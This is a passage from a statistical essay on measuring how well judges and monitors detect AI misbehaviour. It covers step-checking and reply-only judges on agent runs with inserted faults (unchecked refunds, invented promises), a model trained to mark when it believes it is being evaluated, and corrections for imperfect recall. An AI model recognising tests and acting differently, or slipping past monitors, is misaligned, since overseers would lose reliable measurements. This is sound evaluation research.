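| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Stops early (changes the reply) | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| Adds an invented promise (changes the reply) | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |

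The reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% on the four invisible faults, although it detected none of them. It received the same text for a faulty run as for the original, so it flagged either both or neither. Its recall on these faults was therefore its false-positive rate on the kinds of request where they occurred. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed on an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. The two faults with the highest recall could occur only in runs where a refund was due.

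The false-positive rate has to come from clean runs of the same kind as the faulty ones, and the closest match is the original version of each faulty run. Subtracting the judge's overall false-positive rate would have given the wrong answer here. The judge flagged 33% of all clean runs and had a recall of 76% on wrong refund amounts, which would suggest a Youden's J of 0.43, but its real ability to detect that fault was zero.

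The judge flagged 84% of faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that did not. Without the pairs, it would also seem especially good at catching serious faults. The paired differences were only 39 and 5 points, and they came entirely from the two faults that changed the reply.

A judge can achieve nearly perfect recall by flagging almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that also checked each step, caught 99% of the faults but flagged all 100 clean runs too. Its paired difference was about −1 point.

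*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* treats recall as the main measure for its scanner because users can easily dismiss false positives. This is reasonable if the scanner flags few enough transcripts for someone to check. But a scanner that flags almost every transcript saves users little reading, even if its recall is high.

The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs contained faults like the inserted ones, its precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. The judge rarely compared the final reply with the evidence. It caught 9 of 50 invented promises, including all 8 that used a sentence offering a voucher but only 1 of the 42 that used any of the other three sentences.

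Mohammadi later varied what the judge saw and what it had to do. When the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the paired difference on the four invisible faults was 69 points, compared with 100 when it had to check each step. In the same session, on newer software for running the model, the original reply-only prompt had a recall of 20% to 26% on these faults, and the paired difference was still zero. Its recall had changed by up to 54 points, even though it could not detect these faults on either version of the software.

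### Are inserted faults typical?

A detector's recall on inserted faults predicts its recall on natural ones only if the two are about equally easy to detect. Inserted faults can be easier to detect because the editing leaves clues. In some of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunded one amount but its reply still stated another, which gave the step-checking judge a second sign of the fault. Inserted faults can also be harder to detect, because real runs may contain several related errors, giving a detector more than one chance to notice a problem.

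To compare inserted faults with naturally occurring ones, Mohammadi had the same Qwen model handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops in the same session. The 7 it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the inserted faults always ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request.

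The reply-only judge did better on natural faults than on inserted ones. It flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 that passed the checker, a difference of 46 points. Across all inserted faults, the paired difference was 15 points. Natural faults always changed the reply, while two-thirds of the inserted ones did not. The inserted faults therefore made the reply-only judge look worse than it was on natural faults, and the other judge look better.

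These figures are rough. The 95% interval for 6 out of 13 is about 19% to 75%, and the checker could not detect two of the six kinds of fault. The natural runs also had no faultless originals to be paired with. Ten of the 13 faults occurred when the customer had already received a refund, and the reply-only judge had often flagged clean runs of that kind too. Part of the judge's 46-point difference may therefore be false credit that pairing removes.

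### A model that marks its own awareness

Evaluators can insert a fault into a run, but they can't insert an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Even when a prompt comes from a benchmark, the model may not notice. Donnelly and colleagues wanted the symbol their retrained model adds to its answers to serve as a label for whether the model had noticed.

First, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models called X100. According to the documents, these models add a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model learned to do this, but it also discussed the sign and the possibility of a test in its reasoning. The researchers had another model edit out those discussions, then trained the first model to prefer the edited versions.

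Direct statements about testing strongly affect how often the model adds the sign. When the system prompt identified it as an X100, the model added the sign to 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rate rose to 94% when the prompt also stated that the model was being evaluated. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate below 1% on every set of prompts.

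The researchers then tested whether three methods could predict the sign from the model's internal activity before the sign appeared. The methods were linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates internal activity into words the model is inclined to produce. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random run with the sign higher than a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

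Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method had a median AUC of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the oracles. Under the simplest model from signal detection theory, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a recall of about 20% at a false-positive rate of 5%. These scores may be optimistic because each is the best of many versions.

A method can score highly on one set of prompts without being able to detect awareness. In the reasoning benchmark BBH, every prompt began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the prompt's format.

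The sign may also miss some awareness, because it seems to track whether a prompt looks like an exam question and to miss suspicion about the user's purpose. The trained model added the sign 72% of the time when the original model had described the prompt as a test question, compared with 17% for other prompts. But it added the sign only 11% of the time when the original model had suspected that someone was evaluating its behaviour, compared with 24% for other prompts.

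This could explain some of the poor results, such as those on Triggers, a set of prompts with hints that the situation is a test. The original model suspected an evaluation in 27% of the runs that the judge read, but the trained model added the sign in only 5%. The best probe's AUC on Triggers was 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the trained model recognised some of these tests without adding the sign, a probe that correctly detected its awareness would have received a lower score for doing so. The experiment therefore shows that the methods do not reliably predict the sign, but it is weaker evidence about how well they detect awareness.

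### Estimation without trusted labels

If nobody knows which cases are true, comparing the results of two detectors can still give some information about the recall of each. Ecologists use a similar method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count the marked animals in a second catch.

Suppose one detector finds 60 true cases and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60 cases, so its recall is about 50%. If it found half of all true cases, there must be about 100. The general formula is

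estimated total = cases found by the first × cases found by the second ÷ cases found by both.

The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100 cases. Together the detectors found 80 different cases, so about 20 remain undetected. The first detector found 60 of the estimated 100, a recall of 60%.

The formula assumes that all the counted cases are real. If 10 of each detector's cases were false positives that the other did not flag, the estimate should be 50 × 40 ÷ 30, or about 67. The formula also assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to find a true case whether or not the first found it.

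Shared blind spots make the estimated number of cases too low. Suppose there are 200 cases, but 100 leave no trace in the text that both detectors read. If the detectors found 60 and 50 of the visible cases, with 30 in common, the estimate would still be 100. Their recalls would be 30% and 25%, half of what the calculation suggests. A standard 95% interval would run from about 84 to 115 cases and exclude the true total, because it accounts only for chance variation. If the detectors specialise in different kinds of cases, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

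Repeated runs of the same judge are not independent of each other. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking judge. Of the 50 invented promises, 8 were flagged by at least two samples, 10 by exactly one, and 32 by none. Applying capture–recapture to a typical pair of samples would give a total of roughly 16 to 28, depending on how many of the 8 were flagged by all three samples, when the true total is 50. Using different language models doesn't guarantee independence either, because models with similar training or instructions might also miss the same cases.

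Latent-class models extend this approach to detectors that make false positives. They treat each case's true status as unknown and estimate the true rates, recalls and specificities that best fit how often the detectors agree and disagree. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this with two tests in two populations.

Each population provides three independent proportions, since the shares for "both positive", "only the first positive", "only the second positive" and "both negative" must add up to 100%. Two populations provide six, which equals the number of unknowns (two true rates, two recalls and two specificities). One population would provide only three proportions, too few to estimate its five unknowns.

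The method works only if the true rates differ between the populations and each test has the same recall and specificity in both. The tests' errors must also be independent of each other, both among true cases and among non-cases. The analyst also has to assume that the tests are better than chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with positive and negative swapped.

Two AI models could serve as the two populations, but the method would then assume that each detector has the same recall on both models. An evaluator often needs to find out whether that is true, and the data can't test it because all six proportions are needed to estimate the six unknowns. A third population would add three proportions but only one unknown, which would allow some check of the assumptions.

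A latent-class model can fit the data well even if it has identified the wrong property. If two judges respond only to explicit statements about being tested, the latent-class model will divide the runs by whether they contain such statements. Both judges could then appear to have high recall, even if they missed every run in which the evaluated model recognised the test without saying so.

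## Correcting measured rates and gaps

An evaluator who knows a detector's recall and specificity can solve the measurement equation for the true rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate and dividing by J gives

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a measured rate by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing the result by J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. The monitor with 30% recall and 95% specificity has a false positive rate of 5% and a J of 0.25. It flags 10% of model A's runs and 7.5% of model B's, so the corrected rates are (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.25, or 20%, for A and (0.075 − 0.05) ÷ 0.25, or 10%, for B, which match the true rates.

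If the evaluator wrongly believes that specificity is 93%, J becomes 0.23, and the corrected rates are 0.03 ÷ 0.23, or 13%, for A and 0.005 ÷ 0.23, or 2%, for B. An error of two percentage points turns a twofold difference into a sixfold one. At an assumed specificity of 92%, B's corrected rate would be −2%. Analysts usually report a negative rate as zero, but it is also a sign that the assumed specificity may be too low.

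The corrected gap, which is the measured gap divided by J, hardly changes, rising from 10 points to 10.9. In the ratio, J cancels:

corrected ratio = (measured rate of A − false-positive rate) ÷ (measured rate of B − false-positive rate).

A mistake about recall therefore changes the corrected gap but not the corrected ratio. If the evaluator assumed 25% recall instead of 30%, the corrected rates would be 25% and 12.5%, and their ratio would still be 2.

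### The variance of a corrected rate

In practice, evaluators estimate recall and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of cases with both a trusted label and the detector's label. Suppose it contains m₁ true cases and m₀ non-cases, and the detector then checks n new runs. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

The variance of the corrected rate is approximately [measured rate × (1 − measured rate) ÷ n + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + (true rate)² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ m₁] ÷ J², where n is the number of cases used to measure the rate, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known negatives and known positives used to estimate specificity and recall, and J is recall + specificity − 1.

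The term with n reflects chance variation in how many of the new runs the detector flags. The term with m₀ reflects uncertainty about specificity, and the term with m₁ reflects uncertainty about recall. An error in specificity affects the estimate in proportion to the share of clean runs, and an error in recall affects it in proportion to the share of true cases, so these last two terms include the squares of those shares.

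For model A, with 1,000 new runs and a calibration set of 100 true cases and 100 clean runs, the three terms are about 0.00009, 0.00030 and 0.00008. Their sum corresponds to a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Dividing by J squared, which is 0.0625, multiplies the variance by 16 and the standard error by 4, giving a standard error of 8.7 points and a 95% interval from about 3% to 37%.

Running the monitor on even an unlimited number of additional transcripts would reduce the standard error only to 7.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Labelling another 900 clean runs would reduce it to 5.7 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample, about 10 true cases and 10 non-cases, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups.

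The corrected interval is wide, but it is more reliable than the usual interval around the raw score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases. Their corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The usual intervals almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

### When correction does more harm than good

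Correction removes a systematic error but adds random error, so it can increase the total error. Model B's measured rate of 7.5% is 2.5 points too low. With 1,000 runs, its typical (root-mean-square) error, including chance variation, is 2.6 points. The corrected rate is right on average, but with the same calibration set its standard error is 8.7 points, more than three times as large. Even if the evaluator knew recall and specificity exactly, the standard error would be 3.3 points. For model A, whose measured rate is 10 points too low, correction slightly reduces the typical error.

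*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that reached the same general conclusion. Reporting the raw rate is not a good solution, though, because the evaluator can't tell from it whether the true rate is near the point where the monitor's errors cancel, as B's is.

Using the human labels directly may work better. If reviewers labelled 200 randomly chosen runs of model A and ignored the monitor, the standard error would be 2.8 points, about a third of that of the Rogan–Gladen correction with 200 labels and 1,000 extra runs.

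Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge estimates the true rate better than the human labels used to calibrate it, assuming that the judge can label an unlimited number of further cases. If recall and specificity are equal and the calibration set is large, both must exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, the judge is better only for true rates between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

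### A larger gap with the same evidence

Correcting a measured gap enlarges it but does not strengthen the evidence that a gap exists. Greenland and Gustafson found something similar for evidence about the direction of an association. With 1,000 runs per model, the measured gap of 2.5 points has a standard error of 1.26 points. If J is known exactly, the corrected gap of 10 points has a standard error of 5.05 points. Both gaps are 1.98 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold for significance.

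Estimating J adds uncertainty. With a shared calibration set of 100 true cases and 100 clean runs, the standard error rises to 5.4 points, and the approximate 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from −0.7 to 20.7 points. If the error rates are equal, this extra uncertainty affects the estimated size of the difference, but the test for whether there is a difference still uses the raw data.

### Prediction-powered inference

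The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses human labels only to estimate the detector's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them to estimate the true rate directly, then uses the detector to improve that estimate. PPI++, a refined version, would work as follows for model A.

1. Reviewers label 200 randomly chosen runs and find misbehaviour in 46 of them, or 23%.
2. The monitor flags 24 of the same 200 runs, or 12%.
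3. The monitor flags 10% of 1,000 other runs, which suggests that the labelled runs happened to contain more misbehaviour than usual.
4. The evaluator lowers the reviewers' 23% by a fraction of the 2-point difference between the monitor's two rates.

The estimate is

reviewers' rate + λ × (monitor's rate on the other runs − monitor's rate on the labelled runs),

where λ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the best weight is

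λ = [n ÷ (n + m)] × J × true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ [measured rate × (1 − measured rate)],

with m the number of labelled runs and n the number of others. If the reviewers confirm 14 of the 24 flags, λ is about 0.33, and the estimate is 23% − 0.33 × 2%, or 22.3%.

Other weights give other estimators. With a weight of 0, the monitor has no effect and the estimate stays at 23%. A weight of 1 gives the original PPI estimator and an estimate of 21%. Fiedler shows that a weight of 1 ÷ J reproduces the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Here that weight is about 4.2, so the 2-point difference that arose by chance lowers the estimate by more than 8 points, to 14.6%.

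The next table gives the standard error of each method, in percentage points, when the true rate is 20% and reviewers label 200 random runs out of 1,200.

| Method | Recall 30%, specificity 95% | Recall 90%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| PPI | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.7 | 1.9 |

All three corrections improve on the labels alone when the detector is good. When it is poor, PPI++ gives it little weight and relies mostly on the labels, while Rogan–Gladen still divides by a small J.

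Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. PPI++ has an even lower variance, and for yes-or-no labels no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++. The proof assumes the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases. In their simulations with recall and specificity both at 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

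They also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose widest interval covered almost every possible rate. But PPI++ may have gained little from these judges, which were weak (J between 0.14 and 0.46). By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

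### When the calibration set is not a random sample

True cases are often rare, so evaluators may deliberately build a calibration set with many of them. Suppose half of the 200 labelled runs contain misbehaviour, although the true rate for model A is 20%. The monitor would flag 17.5% of the labelled runs and 10% of the others. PPI++ would lower the labelled rate of 50% only to about 47%, and the original PPI would lower it to 42.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 20% on average, because recall and specificity don't depend on how many true cases are in the calibration set.

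This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations, true accuracy was always 50% on the test cases but varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while the other methods they compared, including PPI, were biased whenever the two accuracies differed. A calibration set collected once and reused for months will often differ from new data in this way.

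Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different data. PPI++ is the better choice when the labelled runs are a random sample from the model under test. If the calibration set is enriched or old, the PPI++ estimate can be 27 points too high, and its smaller variance does not make up for that error.

When the number of true cases changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction remains accurate only if the cases are as hard to detect as before. In the earlier example of a newer model with subtler misbehaviour, recall fell from 76% to 34%. Correcting the newer model's measured rate of 3.4% with the older model's recall would give 4.5%, less than half the true 10%.

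### Sharing one calibration set between models

Reusing a calibration set is tempting when a new model arrives and someone has already labelled the old one's output. Fiedler derives the error that this causes. If an evaluator corrects model A's rate with recall and specificity measured on model B, then in large samples

error in A's corrected rate = [true rate of A × difference in recall − (1 − true rate of A) × difference in specificity] ÷ J on B,

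where each difference is A's value minus B's. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ avoids this problem by requiring labels for each model, which doubles the labelling for a comparison of two models if each needs a full set.

In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points and the judge's J on one of them was 0.3. As J on the other model rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the error from shared calibration grew until the corrected gap was further from the true gap than the raw gap was. PPI++ with separate labels stayed comparatively stable.

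Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. One-third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Gemma 3 were a new challenger.

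| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |

The next table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

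| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, same total number of labels as shared | 14.9 | 13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
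| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 | 13.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges scored it well below Qwen 2.5. Correction with shared calibration made the error much worse. With Mistral Large as the judge, it divided the measured gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38, which widened the gap to −33.0. The 95% interval (−49.3 to −19.4) was entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong winner.

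The main cause was unequal recall. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma 4 also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, which suggests that the difference came more from the answers than from either judge. The definition of a true case may explain part of the difference. The answer key credits any correct final choice, while Fiedler told the judges to accept only reasoning that was accurate and sufficient, so a right answer with poor reasoning would count as a miss.

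Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the confident mistake, but the results were too uncertain to be useful. The interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to 52.8 points. On Gemma 3, Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was so close to zero that the corrected accuracy could be almost anything.

PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead by about 9 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true gap. Fiedler treats this as a reason to doubt every method when the judge is so poor. But a poor judge does not fully explain the error, because PPI++ relies mostly on the true labels in that case. All four estimates used the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky split would have affected them all, though it would have to be very unlucky to produce an error this large.

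The mathematics results are more worrying in one respect, because the diagnostics looked acceptable. J was moderate on both models, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet shared calibration put Gemma significantly behind with both judges, even though the models were practically tied. With Mistral Large, the correction underestimated Gemma's accuracy by 7.3 points, and the error formula accounts for 5.4 of them.

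An interval that includes zero may only mean that the calibration set is too small to reveal a difference. With J near 0.5 and accuracy near 74%, the judge's recall on the two models must match within about 0.7 points to keep the error below one point. Checking that would take more than 10,000 labelled correct answers from each model, if the two samples were independent. Shared calibration is therefore a poor way to decide which of two nearly equal models is better. The PPI++ estimates for mathematics were all within about a point of the true values, and their intervals included those values.

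Fiedler's additional results for law show that a measured gap can be nearly correct even when the rates are wrong. Mistral Large scored the models at 72% and 70%, although their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The two errors were almost equal, so the raw gap of 2.5 points was very close to the true gap of 2.6. Shared calibration changed the gap to 12.6 points, and separate calibration changed it to −13.0. In Fiedler's engineering results, the same judge measured a gap of 9.3 points when the true gap was 1.2, and shared calibration raised the measured gap to 20.8.

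Fiedler concludes with a checklist for reports that rely on a judge model:

- Say whether the results are raw or corrected, and name the method of correction.
- Treat a comparison between models as a separate task from estimating one model's accuracy, because it needs different calibration and different checks.
- Report the size of the calibration set and whether the models share it, and justify any sharing.
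- Give confidence intervals and state which sources of random variation they include. If both models answered the same questions, keep the pairs together when calculating them.
- Report recall, specificity and J, with intervals.
- For a comparison, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
- If J is low or differs between models, weaken the claim, and do not pick the method that gives the most favourable result.

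These checks require some true labels from each model, so running them requires part of the labeling work that shared calibration was meant to avoid.

### Wrong assumptions about equal errors

Epidemiologists often have no labelled data of their own, so they take recall and specificity from published studies, which seldom report them separately for the groups being compared. In *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when the analyst guesses wrongly about whether the groups have equal error rates.

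A simulation included 10,000 people in whom an exposure had no connection with a disease, so the true odds ratio was 1. An imperfect measurement classified people as exposed or unexposed. When its recall and specificity were both 95% among ill people and 90% among the others, the measured odds ratio was 0.75. A correction that assumed equal error rates in the two groups changed it to 0.56, which is further from the truth. When the measurement was less accurate among ill people, the same correction raised the odds ratio from 1.42 to 1.95.

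Assuming unequal errors when the errors were equal also biased the result. The measured odds ratio was correct at 1.00, but a correction that assumed better measurement among ill people raised it to 1.54.

Johnson and colleagues then used a survey of 8,123 American women that recorded both reported and measured height and weight. The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 with the measured values and 5.53 with the reported ones. Corrections based on five published studies gave median estimates from 6.39 to 9.37. Every estimate that relied on a wrong assumption about equality was further from 6.06 than the uncorrected 5.53.

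The uncorrected odds ratio was close to the true one because two errors partly cancelled. Self-reports identified 92% of obese women with diabetes but only 83% of obese women without it. If recall had been 83% in both groups, the errors would have shrunk the measured odds ratio to about 4.2. The higher recall among women with diabetes raised it to 5.5. A correction that assumes equal errors in both groups reverses only the shrinkage, so its estimate is too high.

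Johnson and colleagues allowed for uncertainty by drawing recall and specificity at random from a range of values, thousands of times, but the 95% intervals still often excluded the true value when the assumption of equal errors was wrong. They recommend reporting results under several assumptions, including unequal errors, and treating the outcome as a range of plausible values.

### When recall is known only within a range

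An evaluator can apply this advice without choosing any probabilities. Suppose a monitor flags 6% of one model's runs and 3% of another's. It never flags a clean run, and its recall is between 30% and 60% for each model but may differ between them. The first model's true rate is then between 10% (6 ÷ 0.6) and 20% (6 ÷ 0.3), and the second's is between 5% and 10%. The true gap is between 0 points, if the rates are 10% and 10%, and 15 points, if they are 20% and 5%.

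What the evaluator is willing to assume about the two recalls determines how much this range narrows.

| Assumption about recall (30% to 60% on each model) | True gap, in points | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on both models | 5 to 10 | 2 |
| Differs by a factor of at most 1.25 | 3.75 to 12 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Any value on each model | 0 to 15 | 1 to 4 |

These bounds don't account for sampling error, which would extend the widest range to about −4 to 20 points with 1,000 runs per model. Even with unlimited runs, the range would be −1.5 to 16.6 points if each model's false-positive rate could separately be anything up to 1%.

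The midpoint of the bounds, 7.5 points, is no better supported than any other value in the range unless the evaluator knows more about recall. Narrowing the range requires labelled cases from each model.

An evaluator who can't give even a range for recall can still calculate the tipping point, which is how unequal recall would have to be to explain the whole difference. With perfect specificity, it equals the ratio of the measured rates. The models with measured rates of 6% and 3% could have equal true rates only if the monitor's recall on the first were twice its recall on the second. In the example above, recalls of 60% and 30% are only just possible, so the lower bound on the gap is exactly zero.

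If the detector has the same known false-positive rate on both models, the evaluator subtracts it from each measured rate before dividing. The result is the tipping point, the ratio of J values (sensitivity minus false-positive rate) at which the models' true rates would be equal. For measured rates of 10% and 7.5% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the tipping point is 5 ÷ 2.5, or 2. Dividing the raw rates gives 1.33, which understates how much J would have to differ between the models to explain the whole gap.

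Sampling error lowers the tipping point, so a smaller difference in recall could explain the measured gap. With 1,000 runs per model and measured rates of 6% and 3%, the 95% interval for the ratio of the rates is about 1.3 to 3.1. The data would therefore be compatible with equal true rates if recall were 1.3 times as high on the first model as on the second, for example 39% and 30%.

Whether a tipping point of 2 is reassuring depends on the detector and the models. Duzan and Stickland's monitor detected one kind of influence on answers 15 times as often in one model as in the average of six others, so a twofold difference in flags would be weak evidence of a real difference there. It would be stronger evidence if the detector's recall were above 80% on labelled samples from both models being compared.

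Unequal false-positive rates could also explain a difference. If the measured rates are 6% and 3%, a false-positive rate about 3 points higher on the first model would be enough. Reviewers can check this more easily than unequal recall, because they only need to read the flagged runs. If they confirm nearly all of the first model's flags, false positives can't explain the gap, and the remaining uncertainty is about the cases the monitor missed.

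## What few or no detections show about absence

When a detector finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it was to find something if there was anything to find. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a transcript contains misbehaviour, and a monitor with perfect specificity doesn't flag it. A clean transcript never gets a flag, while one with misbehaviour escapes with a probability of one minus recall. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which updates the odds:

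odds of misbehaviour after no flag = prior odds × (1 − recall).

With 90% recall, a missing flag lowers the probability of misbehaviour from 50% to 9%. With 30% recall the probability falls only to 41%, and with 5% recall to 49%. If the monitor also raises false alarms, the multiplier on the odds of misbehaviour becomes (1 − recall) ÷ specificity. When J (recall + specificity − 1) is 0, this multiplier is 1, so a missing flag leaves the probability unchanged.

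### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Altman and Bland (1995), in a short note titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling clinical trials "negative" when their results were not statistically significant. One trial compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins in the gullet. It had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800, and it had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by a worthwhile amount. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

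That inference was bad because "not significant" was about 95% likely whether or not the worthwhile difference existed. The result was therefore no evidence on that question. The confidence interval did provide some evidence against differences larger than 20 points.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be true in general. If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking and not finding it must make the hypothesis less probable, because the probability before the search is an average of the two possible probabilities after it. Sober therefore read the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

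Strevens (2008), replying to Sober in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests that the slogan means absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence of absence. Suppose an expedition digs for fossils of a form intermediate between two species and finds none. Everyone can agree that this outcome was certain if the form never existed. But the chance of missing the form if it did exist depends on where it lived, how its remains might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists may agree that the empty dig counts against the form's existence and still have no common basis for saying how much.

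Sober's reading of "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" fits a detector with low recall, and Strevens's fits one whose recall is unknown. If evaluators have measured a recall of 90% on the relevant kind of case, a null result divides the odds of presence by ten, so neither reading supports the slogan. Altman and Bland don't really disagree with Sober, because they were objecting to strong conclusions drawn from weak searches.

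Strevens sets aside cases in which nobody completed the search, for instance because the expedition's truck broke down. These cases provide no evidence either way. The quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied was close to such a case, because nobody had connected it to the judge.

### The rule of three with imperfect recall

Evaluators usually want to know how often a model misbehaves, so they check many runs. With perfect specificity, a run produces a detection only if it contains misbehaviour and the detector catches it, which has a probability of recall × true rate. If the runs are independent, then

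chance of no detections in n runs = (1 − recall × true rate)ⁿ.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs. A perfect detector would almost certainly find at least one case in 1,000 runs. A detector with 20% recall would catch misbehavior in only 0.2% of runs, so its chance of finding none in 1,000 runs is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate. A 95% limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this happens when n × recall × true rate is about 3:

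upper 95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ (n × recall).

With full recall this is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for more than 30 operations in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 1 or 2%.

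The same reasoning applies with a few detections, but the limit is higher. The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one confirmed detection and 7.8 after three. The table gives the upper 95% limit on the true rate after 1,000 runs.

| Confirmed detections | Recall 100% | Recall 20% | Recall 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 15.5% |

A single confirmed case also proves that the misbehaviour occurs, which no number of clean runs can disprove.

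These limits hold only if every counted detection is real. Reviewers can come close to ensuring this by reading each flagged case and dismissing the false ones, but they may also dismiss some real cases. The recall in the formula is then the detector's recall multiplied by the share of real flagged cases that reviewers confirm. If the detector catches 50% of real cases and reviewers confirm 80% of those, the combined recall is 40%.

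Uncertainty about recall raises the limit further. In an earlier example, reviewers estimated a monitor's recall at 45%, with an interval from about 18% to 87%. After 1,000 runs with no detections, a recall of 45% gives a limit of 0.7%, while the more cautious figure of 18% gives 1.7%.

### Comparing and combining zeros

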